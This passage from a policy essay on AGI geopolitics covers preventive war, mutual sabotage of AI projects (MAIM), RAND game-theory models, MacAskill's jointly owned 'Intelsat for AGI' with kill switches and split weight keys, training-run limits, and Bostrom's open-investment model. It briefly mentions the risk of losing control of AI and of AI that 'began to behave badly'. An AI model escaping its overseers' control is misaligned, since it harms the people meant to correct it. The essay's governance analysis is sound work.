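A rival would have the same reason to attack a private project as a government one if the company were about to build ASI and Washington could use it. Ownership matters more to Katzke and Futerman's argument that the extreme centralisation needed to keep out spies would also leave a project more exposed to a single strike.

### Would nuclear weapons still deter an attack?

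James Fearon disputed the idea of a decisive military advantage in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection. He thought a country with AGI would still be vulnerable to nuclear attack, even by a country without it. The weaker country could move its missiles, use decoys and disconnect its control systems from outside networks. If missile defences became almost perfect, it could smuggle small bombs across the border. The stronger country's leaders couldn't be confident that a disarming first strike would work, because they could never test one.

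Fearon gave the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, but whose weapons still make it very dangerous to invade. On this view, even enormous economic growth from AGI wouldn't let the United States conquer China, so China would have less reason to start a war to prevent that growth. But Fearon thought AGI could help a country take less vital territory, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, so a country might still fear losing something important, though not its existence.

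Leaders might attack even if Fearon is right, because they act on what they believe about AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government after a hypothetical AGI breakthrough. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. The exercises are weak evidence about how the Chinese government would act, since the participants were advising the US, but they show how much a response can depend on a belief that nobody has been able to test.

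*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that would increase the pressure to attack. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examined three scenarios and judged war unlikely in all of them. It found that a country was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

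So the country with the leading project might be the attacker. The two-period rule still applies with the roles reversed, since a country with a monopoly today expects to be relatively weaker once its rival catches up. Private ownership of the leading laboratory would not remove this temptation, because the government would still decide whether to go to war.

### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared a single Western AGI project with several competing ones in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they called a rough research note. They thought it was very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad.

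A single project would end the competition between Western companies, which might otherwise lead them to neglect safety. Hadshar and Davidson thought regulation could also reduce this problem, and that some competition helps safety because companies check one another's systems and try to look responsible.

They found the effect on racing with China harder to predict. Combining the West's computing power could speed up its progress and increase the American lead, and a country with a large lead can slow down without being overtaken when its systems become dangerous. But the lead might not grow, because a single project could be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might also centralise its own development, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to pause even with a comfortable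 lead.

They tentatively guessed that racing would intensify, because China would speed up and try harder to steal the project's model weights. A single project would probably be harder to steal from but a more attractive target, and they couldn't say which effect would be stronger. If Katzke and Futerman are right, better security also has a drawback, because a rival that can't steal the weights has more reason to attack.

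Hadshar and Davidson reasoned that a large lead could make the United States less hurried. But in the preventive-war calculation, the same lead would raise p2 for China and give it a stronger reason to act while it still could. The United States could therefore relax just as China became desperate.

They compared one project with several, rather than state with private ownership. A private monopoly would create many of the same dangers as a government one, and a government could run several laboratories. They expected any Western AGI project to work closely with the US government, but thought a single project would be more closely tied to it than several competing companies would be, and would have less reason to sell its AI to the rest of the world.

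### Sabotage as a deterrent

A rival that is afraid to start a war might try sabotage. In the earlier example, an operation that cut p2 from 0.9 to 0.6 would be worth 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 to B. If B expected to lose less than that from retaliation, sabotage would be tempting.

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and then Scale AI chief executive Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Wildeford summarised their reasoning in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the first country to build superintelligence could probably dominate the world, so countries would sabotage any rival project that seemed close to succeeding. If every government expected this, none would try to race ahead.

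Sabotage could begin with covert interference in a model's training and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. It would have to happen before the project succeeded, so governments would need to know how far their rivals had got. Nuclear deterrence depends less on such knowledge, because a country can retaliate after an attack.

Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks the threat to attack a rival's AI project is unconvincing. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war, especially when there is no obvious threshold for attacking. He would rely on restraint, assurances and resilience instead.

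AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defended MAIM against several critics. It pointed out that intelligence agencies and military cyber units already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. It also argued that Chinese analysts are probably as aware of AI's strategic importance as American ones, and that sabotaging a bid for dominance would be self-defence. This is a good reason to expect some sabotage, but even frequent sabotage can fail to deter a rival. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked around 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

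China would also have to fear the American project enough to run these risks. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, set out the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had ASI. But it added that the size of the gap matters more than who gets ASI first. Being a week behind would not be a disaster if Chinese AI always stayed almost as good as American AI.

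Ownership affects how easy a project is to attack. Mueller thought the size and variety of the American AI industry already made it hard to attack effectively, and a government that moved the best work to one site would lose some of that protection. But a government could order its own laboratory to pay for backup sites and stronger defences, while private companies might resist the cost. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller recommended this kind of resilience whether or not the United States wins the race.

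MAIM's supporters might see the vulnerability of a single site as an advantage, because a rival that can disable a project has less reason to panic about it. Mueller considered deliberate vulnerability as a way to reassure rivals, but noted that it would be hard to arrange when several private companies own the targets.

### RAND's models of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), also at RAND, used game theory in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* to study when two countries would race to build AGI. In their model, each country chooses between careful and accelerated development. They defined AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to the economy or the military.

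In their model, the country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of W and the other gets L. (These letters replace the researchers' own, to avoid confusion with states A and B.) If both countries choose the same speed, each has a 0.5 chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x and the faster country's rises to 1 − x, a gain of 0.5 − x. But if either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by r, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AGI.

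A country gains by accelerating against a careful rival if

(0.5 − x)(W − L) > r.

In that case the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country accelerates regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If r is larger than the left side, each country prefers to be careful as long as it expects the other to be, which is the situation Katzke and Futerman described. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate, since it bears r either way.

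Abraham and colleagues assumed that countries guide these choices, and so left out who owns the developers. But ownership could matter in their model through L, which includes what the second country gains from using AGI that the first has built. Suppose W is 10, x is 0.2 and r is 2. If the winner keeps AGI mostly to itself and L is only 2, a country gains 2.4 by accelerating, which is more than it loses. If companies sell AGI to everyone and L rises to 6, it gains only 1.2, and both countries could safely hold back. These numbers are illustrative, and the second case requires that the companies be allowed to sell to the rival.

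In another version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, but it requires each country to be able to tell when the other cheats.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) reaches a gloomier result by including sabotage among the choices. In his basic game, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. Adding sudden "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when he includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or the spread of AGI to other groups.

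These models show what would follow from certain fears and rewards, but they can't tell us which fears Chinese leaders actually have.

### How Beijing sees American AI companies

Private ownership would reassure China only if its leaders believed that the US government couldn't use a company's AI against them. Mueller suggested that they might doubt that Washington could control and use AGI built by an American laboratory. They might also let the Americans build AGI first and then copy it, in which case attacking the laboratory would be foolish. But he offered these only as possibilities, without evidence that Chinese leaders think this way.

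Chinese officials' public statements give a different impression. In October 2022 the foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to keep its technological dominance. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, treating concentrated power as a problem whether states or businesses held it.

Later that month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20 chips it sold in China. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Chinese officials suspected that Nvidia might serve the US government despite being privately owned, although they may also have wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. The episode concerned spying through hardware, so it is weaker evidence of whether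 China would attack an AI laboratory.

Chinese strategists also want nuclear powers to remain vulnerable to one another, as Katzke and Futerman noted. An AI system that threatened China's ability to retaliate would worry them whether a government or a private company owned it.

Who owns a facility can matter little to an attacker. During the Second World War, the Norwegian company Norsk Hydro made heavy water at its Vemork plant, which German scientists wanted for nuclear research. After Germany occupied Norway, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up the heavy-water equipment in February 1943, and American bombers attacked the plant that November. The Allies attacked because the German government controlled what the plant produced, not because of who owned it.

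A Chinese analyst asking the same question about American AI will find mixed evidence in Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon. The company was free to refuse the government's demand, but its refusal did not leave the American military without frontier AI.

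## How would AI owned by several governments be kept from military use?

A Chinese analyst who trusts neither American companies nor the American government might worry less about a project owned by several governments. Supporters of joint ownership hope that the United States would then need its partners' consent before using the AI for war. That would depend mostly on the voting rules, and on what the partners could do if the country with the data centres ignored them. No group of governments owns a frontier model yet, so these arrangements are still only proposals.

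### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill made the most detailed proposal, which includes a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He modelled it on the satellite organisation Intelsat and called it "Intelsat for AGI". He defined AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts, and noted that this is a stricter definition than some people use.

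The project would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would also be founders because the chip industry depends on them. MacAskill left Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries and very large companies could buy shares.

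The organisation would own the models, but it would pay one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop them. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. That is about 160 times the computation used to train Switzerland's Apertus.

Joint ownership on this scale would be expensive. MacAskill thought the largest training run might cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he wanted members to invest in proportion to their shares. The United States would pay $520 billion for such a run.

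### Who would win a vote

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that have neither trained frontier models without permission nor attacked a member. Later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies would have no votes.

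Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The founders together have 67% of the votes, only 0.3 points above two-thirds. If the United States' eight partners split their 15% equally, each would have about 1.9%, so a major decision with no support outside the founders would need all nine of them.

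But the United States could also seek votes from the later members. With enough of those votes, it could reach two-thirds without any other founder, and only the six-of-nine rule would then require it to win over five other founders.

The draft treaty leaves out the six-of-nine rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. It also doesn't specify whether shares without votes count towards the total. If they don't, and companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone. It would also have 67.5% before any of the 23% was sold, if unsold shares don't count. MacAskill expected many of his details to be wrong, and one added sentence could fix this one, but the partners would need to notice the problem before signing.

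### Is military use a major decision?

The draft treaty lists nine kinds of major decision, including which company develops the AI, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, but the list does not include military use.

Some of the listed decisions could cover military use indirectly. Members who vote on when to deploy a model might also vote on whether armies can have it. They could also write limits into the model's "constitution", the principles that developers train it to follow. But once the members had agreed to sell a model to customers in general, a contract with the Pentagon would look like an ordinary sale, which the United States could approve with its 52%.

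Other clauses have similar gaps. A "safe" model must not help "rogue actors" carry out catastrophic plans, but a member's army is not a rogue actor. Countries in good standing would receive a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. That would rule out using the AI to invade those countries, but not using it for intelligence analysis or to defend a member.

A member could also ask to train a large model of its own. Supervisors would have to check that the model could not do much to automate AI research, and a model built to choose bombing targets might well pass. Approving such a model would not be a major decision either, so the United States could give itself permission. Enforcement is a major decision, and the other members have only 48% of the votes, so they could never punish the United States for breaking the treaty.

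The simplest fix would be to add any use by armed forces or intelligence agencies to the list of major decisions. But the plan depends on American consent. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that the plan was meant to give other countries influence over a few decisions and let the United States run the project day to day. Military use is probably one of the decisions the United States would least like to share.

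Even the repaired rule might allow military use in a war like the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The White House published a list of countries that supported the invasion, which included Britain, Australia, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, but not Canada, Germany or New Zealand. With the United States, that makes six of MacAskill's nine founders. The Americans would still have needed about 5% of the votes from later members, but Poland and Spain also supported the war and might have supplied them. Requiring allied consent would restrain a government that wanted to act alone, but would have much less effect on a war its allies supported.

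### Would kill switches stop the host country?

Voting rules don't help if one member takes the models and ignores the votes. MacAskill was mainly worried that the United States would do this once it had AGI, and he proposed two technical safeguards. Neither appears in his draft treaty, which only puts half the computing power on American territory and half on the territory of other founders.

The first safeguard is a kill switch in every data centre, which the leader of any of the nine founding countries could use. A partner that saw the United States breaking the rules could shut down the American sites. But the American government would control the buildings, the power supply and the network cables at those sites. If it planned to seize them, it would presumably disconnect the switches first.

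A switch would be harder to defeat if the chips needed regular permission from enough founders to keep running. Cutting the cables would then only hasten the shutdown. To keep using the chips, the host would have to break their built-in security, though it could take as much time and use as much equipment as it liked.

Shared off switches also create a military risk. If an army relied on the project's AI for air defence, any founder could switch it off during a war, and so could a hacker who broke into the least secure founder's system. The army would want a backup that its allies couldn't switch off, which would defeat the purpose of sharing.

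MacAskill doubted that the United States would accept the switches. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he described a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The partners could punish a seizure by destroying their half of the computing power, but the Americans would still have theirs.

American policy has since moved further from the plan. Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If most of the computers are in the United States, its partners have few that they could destroy.

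### Dividing the weights among nine countries

The second safeguard is to encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody can use them unless six of the nine agree. MacAskill suggested Shamir's secret sharing, a method for dividing the key that unlocks the weights.

A small example shows how it works. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. The project picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives the three countries the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One country alone can draw a line through its point to any number on the axis, so it can't tell what the key is. If six countries out of nine have to agree, the project uses a curve that takes six points to fix, and five countries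 together still learn nothing. (Real systems use a slightly different arithmetic, which makes this strictly true.)

The mathematics is sound, but it protects the weights only in storage. While a model is training or answering questions, the chips must use the actual weights, and half of those chips would be in the United States. Some modern chips keep data encrypted until it is inside the processor. This works reasonably well against a cloud company trying to read its customers' data, but researchers have broken several of these protections when they had physical access to the machines, as a host government would.

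A host government might also be able to get its own model without stealing the project's. If the project's contractor is an American company, its engineers know how they trained the model, and the US government could hire or compel them to train another.

The partners would also have leverage from outside the data centres. The Netherlands could stop servicing ASML's chip-making machines, and Japan could withhold materials. These measures would hurt the American chip industry over months or years, but chips already installed would keep working. If AGI quickly gave its owner a decisive advantage, the measures would take effect too late. In its earlier study of Intelsat, Forethought left open whether anyone could enforce members' promises in that case.

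These safeguards would make a seizure slower and more obvious. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan was meant to have a similar effect by spreading nuclear plants among countries. The partners would still benefit, because a government that has to break into a data centre can't pretend it is following the treaty.

### A consortium with a monopoly

In 2023, AI safety researchers proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Governments would jointly run a single secure institution that built the most advanced AI, and would ban everyone else from building it. A global limit on the computing power used to train any model would support the ban. The consortium would also have a kill switch for halting development or withdrawing a model in an emergency.

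MAGIC's supporters mainly worried about losing control of AI and described the consortium's mission as safety. That mission would not by itself exclude armed forces. A member could argue that safety requires the consortium to defend its members' networks against hackers, and might then ask it to find weaknesses in the hackers' own networks. The members would need a separate rule on military work and a voting system in which no government could win alone.

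The monopoly would make such a rule much stronger than Anthropic's terms of service were, because the Pentagon would have no other legal supplier of comparable AI. But it would also give the Pentagon a reason to take over the consortium, or to keep the United States from joining. MAGIC would leave narrow AI, built for particular tasks, to other developers, so armies could keep using software that recognises tanks in drone footage.

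### What people mean by a CERN for AI

Plans for a "CERN for AI" usually involve less than this. Some people mean by the term a shared laboratory for AI safety research, which MacAskill distinguished from his own plan. Others mean shared computers. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, described a plan for large AI computing centres in Europe as "akin to a CERN for AI". The centres would let European researchers and companies train their own models.

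In that version, governments would help pay for the computers, but users would normally own the models they train. Military use would depend on the centre's terms of use and on what each user did with its model afterwards. Member governments would have little reason to seize the models, since they could train or buy others.

A research centre without a monopoly could probably keep a ban on military work, as CERN has, because armies could go to private companies instead. For the same reason, the ban would hardly reduce military use of AI. It would mainly reassure scientists who don't want to work on weapons, which might help the centre recruit them.

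The ban could also be weakened if Europe felt more threatened. The EU's main research programme focused exclusively on civil applications when it began in 2021. In April 2025, amid war in Ukraine and doubts about American protection, the European Commission proposed letting one of the programme's funds support start-ups that work on defence.

### Delay, leaks and a world government

MacAskill listed bureaucracy as a drawback of an international project, which might cause the project to fall behind competitors or make dangerous mistakes. To limit this, he proposed letting the United States decide most questions alone and starting with a few allies. Intelsat offers some precedent for this, since Forethought found that its first agreements took only two years to negotiate and its members made most decisions unanimously.

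Military use is harder to control when a member needs to act quickly. A government under attack will not wait while nine countries consult their parliaments, so it would probably insist on an exception for emergencies and want to define an emergency itself. Members could approve some defensive uses in advance and require a vote on everything else. They would then have to agree on what counts as defensive, which states have long disputed.

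Having more members also means more people could leak the weights or training methods, a risk shown by Khan's theft from a Dutch subcontractor. But private companies may be unable to protect their models alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that stopping determined states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help, and gives this as one reason to expect more state involvement. A jointly owned project would get that help from several governments, but it would be only as secure as its most careless member.

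The objection about concentrated power is more serious. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first AGI project might turn into a world government by accident. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, whoever decided what the AI obeyed could outmatch every army, and the project's board would have that power even if nobody had meant to give it to them.

The note recommends a coalition of democracies, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. This is a reasonable argument against ownership by a single country. But the note also concedes that outsiders could check one country more easily than a coalition, which would have more military power and might control the whole supply of advanced chips. A private company would be the easiest to check, because its own government could take it over.

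MacAskill's treaty is only an interim arrangement, to last until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first. When Intelsat's members renegotiated, the United States gave up its majority, but its lead in satellites was already shrinking. After AGI, the US lead in AI might be growing, which would leave its partners little to bargain with.

### How the alliance would look from outside

Most of the founders are formal American military allies, and China would not be a founder. MacAskill encouraged it to join later, but even if it bought the entire 23%, it would lack the third of the votes needed to block a major decision.

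China could also stay outside the project and remain in good standing if it stopped training frontier models. It would then get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the promise about sovereignty, and a share of the reserved 10% of equity. The project would divide half of that 10% equally among countries and half by population, so China would get about 0.9% of the total equity. A country that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the project's members.

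Chinese leaders would probably see this as a demand to give up their own AI in return for promises that the alliance could later break. The threat to cut off trade might make this commitment problem worse, as Dale Copeland's account of Japan in 1941 suggests.

MacAskill counted a greater risk of racing or conflict with China as a drawback of his plan compared with a project led by the United Nations. *AGI and World Government* warns that excluded countries might steal weights, neglect safety or bomb data centres, and recommends offering them large benefits and "credible reassurances". Nobody has shown how to make the reassurances credible. Giving excluded countries some chips, or part of the key to the weights, might be more convincing than a promise, but the founders would then have to trust those countries.

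Bringing China in from the start would address the problem more directly. According to Forethought, this could reduce racing and the risk of war, but it would also slow the negotiations and make it harder to share technology with military uses. Members that expect to fight one another are unlikely to contribute their best AI to a shared project. Including China would therefore make the project better for peace but much less likely to happen.

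Still, a fair argument for the alliance is that, with fewer competitors, it would face less pressure to build dangerous military systems and could more easily pause if its AI began to behave badly. When MacAskill published the plan in January 2026, he still tentatively thought it desirable, but he was more hesitant than when he first wrote it. He had come to give more weight to the possibilities that AI would improve less explosively and that ordinary commercial incentives would make it safe.

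### Inspecting AI without owning it

Governments could also leave AI with its present owners and agree on limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for the strictest kind, which would stop governments and companies from building superintelligence too early, whoever owns the laboratory. The reason is that developers don't write an AI system's behaviour line by line, as they would with ordinary software, and nobody can read most of a model's weights well enough to find out what it will do.

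A treaty could keep such AI from military use by limiting the size of training runs. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in training. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take 100,000 such chips nine or ten months, and inspectors could hardly overlook a building that holds so many chips, or its electricity supply. With a million chips, however, the same run would take about a month. Newer chips are faster, and better training methods need fewer operations, so the limit would have to fall over time.

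The usual model for the inspectors is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. Copying it exactly would exempt the most important countries, because under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which relies on these inspections, the United States, China and three other nuclear powers can choose which of their sites to open to inspection. Any country can also leave the treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. A country with a million chips could break a training limit before its notice expires.

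A limit on training also does very little to stop armies from using existing AI. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a single server can run a model the size of Apertus. Inspectors looking for giant training runs would not notice an army using a copy of a model to choose targets. A training treaty would leave most current military uses in place, from office work to cyber attack.

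It could still reduce the risk of war. If two rivals can see that neither is training larger AI, neither has to fear a sudden jump in the other's strength. Each army keeps its present AI, but that matters little for this purpose. The inspectors' reports would also show each side where the other's data centres are, though satellites can find most of them already.

A consortium of governments with the right voting rules could refuse to supply AI to an army, which inspectors can't do. But it would keep building stronger AI, which would continue to frighten anyone outside it. A government that mainly fears preventive war therefore has more reason to want a training limit that includes its rivals, while one that mainly objects to AI in targeting needs a rule about how AI is used.

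Forethought has also described an arrangement that puts off the choice. When AI passed certain thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to write treaties. A month seems very short given how long governments usually take, but the arrangement might still be useful if diplomats had drafts ready.

### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have agreed on very little about how to keep jointly owned AI from military use. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024, does not cover national defence. The EU's AI law exempts systems that are only for military use.

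The United States and China have begun to discuss military AI directly. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump and Xi went a little further when they met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments planned to use it to share testing methods and set up direct alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

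An alert channel could prevent a war that neither side wants. If one country's AI system accidentally attacked another country's power grid, the first government could explain the accident before the second retaliated. The second government might not believe the explanation, since a government that had ordered the attack would offer the same one.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Bessent did not expect the agreement to affect competition between the two countries, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The principle resembles one of the limits Anthropic refused to give up in its dispute with the Pentagon, although Anthropic's limit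 also covered small operations.

The evidence for the agreement is largely Bessent's word. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included it. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI "under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

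Centrum.cz also asked whether a commander would have to approve every strike or could approve a whole operation at once. If one approval is enough, the rule permits almost everything armies do with AI now. An officer in Iran who accepted the Maven Smart System's suggestions every few minutes met the requirement to be "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

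Neither the US nor the Chinese government has explained how anyone would check compliance with their agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Checking would be difficult even if both governments acted in good faith, because a weapon that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the need for approval.

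On 20 November Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. That week he had told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that his Commerce Department had just tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. None of the announced talks concerned joint ownership of AI or a limit on training.

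Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

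## Would shareholders from many countries restrain military use?

A rival government can own part of an American AI company without a treaty if it can buy the shares. The philosopher Nick Bostrom based a proposal on this in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). He considered the existing system of private companies a rough version of his proposal. He wrote that he was not strongly convinced of the idea but wanted people to be able to compare it with more radical plans.

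### Bostrom's open global investment model

In the model, one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to investors around the world. In Bostrom's fullest example, a single American company, AGI Corp, lists on a stock exchange. Private investors, sovereign wealth funds and rival states buy shares, perhaps up to 20% of the company for any one country. The US government regulates AGI Corp and can stop it from releasing unsafe products, but promises not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or make foreigners sell their shares.

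Bostrom thought that rivals who shared in the profits and votes need not be resentful, and might be less willing to join a dangerous race or commit sabotage. He also expected rich and powerful shareholders, in the United States and abroad, to oppose hostile acts that threatened their investment. His argument resembles the capitalist peace theory, except that the rival would own part of the technology it fears.

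He argued that shares might be safer than a treaty. During the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in writing that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but Congress ended the cooperation in 1946. By contrast, foreign shareholders have a constitutional right to compensation if their property is seized, and they can sue in American courts.

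### What the host government could still do

Bostrom conceded that AGI would probably help with military planning, drones, weapons research and cyber attacks even if nobody had designed it for war. He thought the host government would probably want full access to the best systems. It might also stop the company from selling them to other countries, and perhaps to some of the host country's own citizens.

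He accepted that China might therefore continue its own AGI projects even if it owned many shares and trusted Washington to respect them. He wrote that a share in American companies was at present "certainly not enough" to make rivals give up, though it might make their efforts less urgent or smaller. He thought a great power might step back if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing risked human extinction.

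His defence was that the realistic alternatives are worse, because China would have even more reason to build its own AGI if the American project belonged to the US government or to a company closed to foreign investors. The comparison is fair, but it is a better reason to keep today's companies open to foreign investors than to expect much restraint from them.

Sales restrictions are already a business risk. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that future US rules could stop it from serving users with links to China. Under such rules, a Chinese shareholder could own part of a company whose products it was not allowed to buy.

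Parts of the model could also alarm a rival. To an analyst in Beijing, AGI Corp could look much like a national project with foreign investors. Bostrom suggested that governments might help the company build a big lead, for example by restricting its competitors' access to advanced chips. He also thought that if AI progress became very fast, the company might need close ties to the government, with officials working inside it.

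### Would a share of the profits be worth waiting for?

Shareholders have a claim on a company's profits but no right to use its AI model. If a Chinese fund owned 20% of AGI Corp, it could not demand a fifth of the company's cyber weapons in a war. The fund's share of the profits would have to be valuable enough to make up for China's weaker position.

In the earlier preventive-war calculation, state B attacked because it would lose 1.2 by waiting and A could offer it only 0.5 in compensation. Suppose B also owns 20% of A's AI company and would lose the shares if it attacked. To prevent the attack, the shares must be worth at least the remaining 0.7, so the whole company must be worth at least 3.5. That is more than the entire future value of the disputed province, which was 3. If B thinks there is only an even chance that A will respect its shares once A is stronger, the company must be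 worth at least 7.

AGI might be that valuable. But a stronger A could leave the shares alone and demand more of the province instead, knowing that B now had more to lose from a war. The shares would then bring B no overall gain. They are a promise about the future, and B's problem was that it could not rely on A's promises.

Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion that Russia's central bank held in their countries. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, later said that nobody predicting sanctions could have imagined the freeze. If he was telling the truth, the reserves failed to deter the invasion partly because Russia did not expect to lose them.

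A 20% stake in Anthropic would have been worth about the same amount at its listing. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the company's value at the offer price at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares that employees and others may receive later. China would know from the Russian case what could happen to such a stake. That might make China more careful about starting a war, or it might persuade China not to buy the stake.

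A government planning an attack could also sell its shares first. Selling $300 billion of shares in one company would be hard to hide, so a sudden sale might at least warn the host.

### How a host can seize shares

The United States seized German property on a large scale in the First World War. The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 created an Alien Property Custodian to hold enemy property in trust, and in 1918 Congress let him sell it. That December, a month after the fighting ended, he auctioned the American business of the German company Bayer for about $5.3 million.

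In 1926 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could take enemy property without compensating the owners. The constitutional protection that Bostrom relied on therefore fails in the case that matters most here, a war between the host country and the shareholder's country. Other foreigners have stronger protection. In 1931 the Court ruled that the government owed compensation to a Russian shipping company whose property it had taken, because the company was a friendly foreigner.

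Investing through a neutral country may not protect foreign shareholders from seizure. In 1942 the US government seized General Aniline & Film, an American chemical company, because it believed the Swiss company holding most of the shares was a front for the German firm IG Farben. The government kept the business until 1965.

A freeze, unlike a seizure, leaves the owner with legal title. Russia still has title to its frozen reserves but cannot use them, and in 2024 the G7 countries agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and repay the loans from the income on frozen Russian assets. An American president can freeze foreign property in a declared emergency, even without a war, and the owner of frozen shares generally can't sell or vote them. Bostrom acknowledged the danger of freezes and seizures, but noted that courts can often review them and that owners sometimes get compensation later. But a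 court case that takes years would do little to help a shareholder stop a military operation.

### How many votes would foreigners have?

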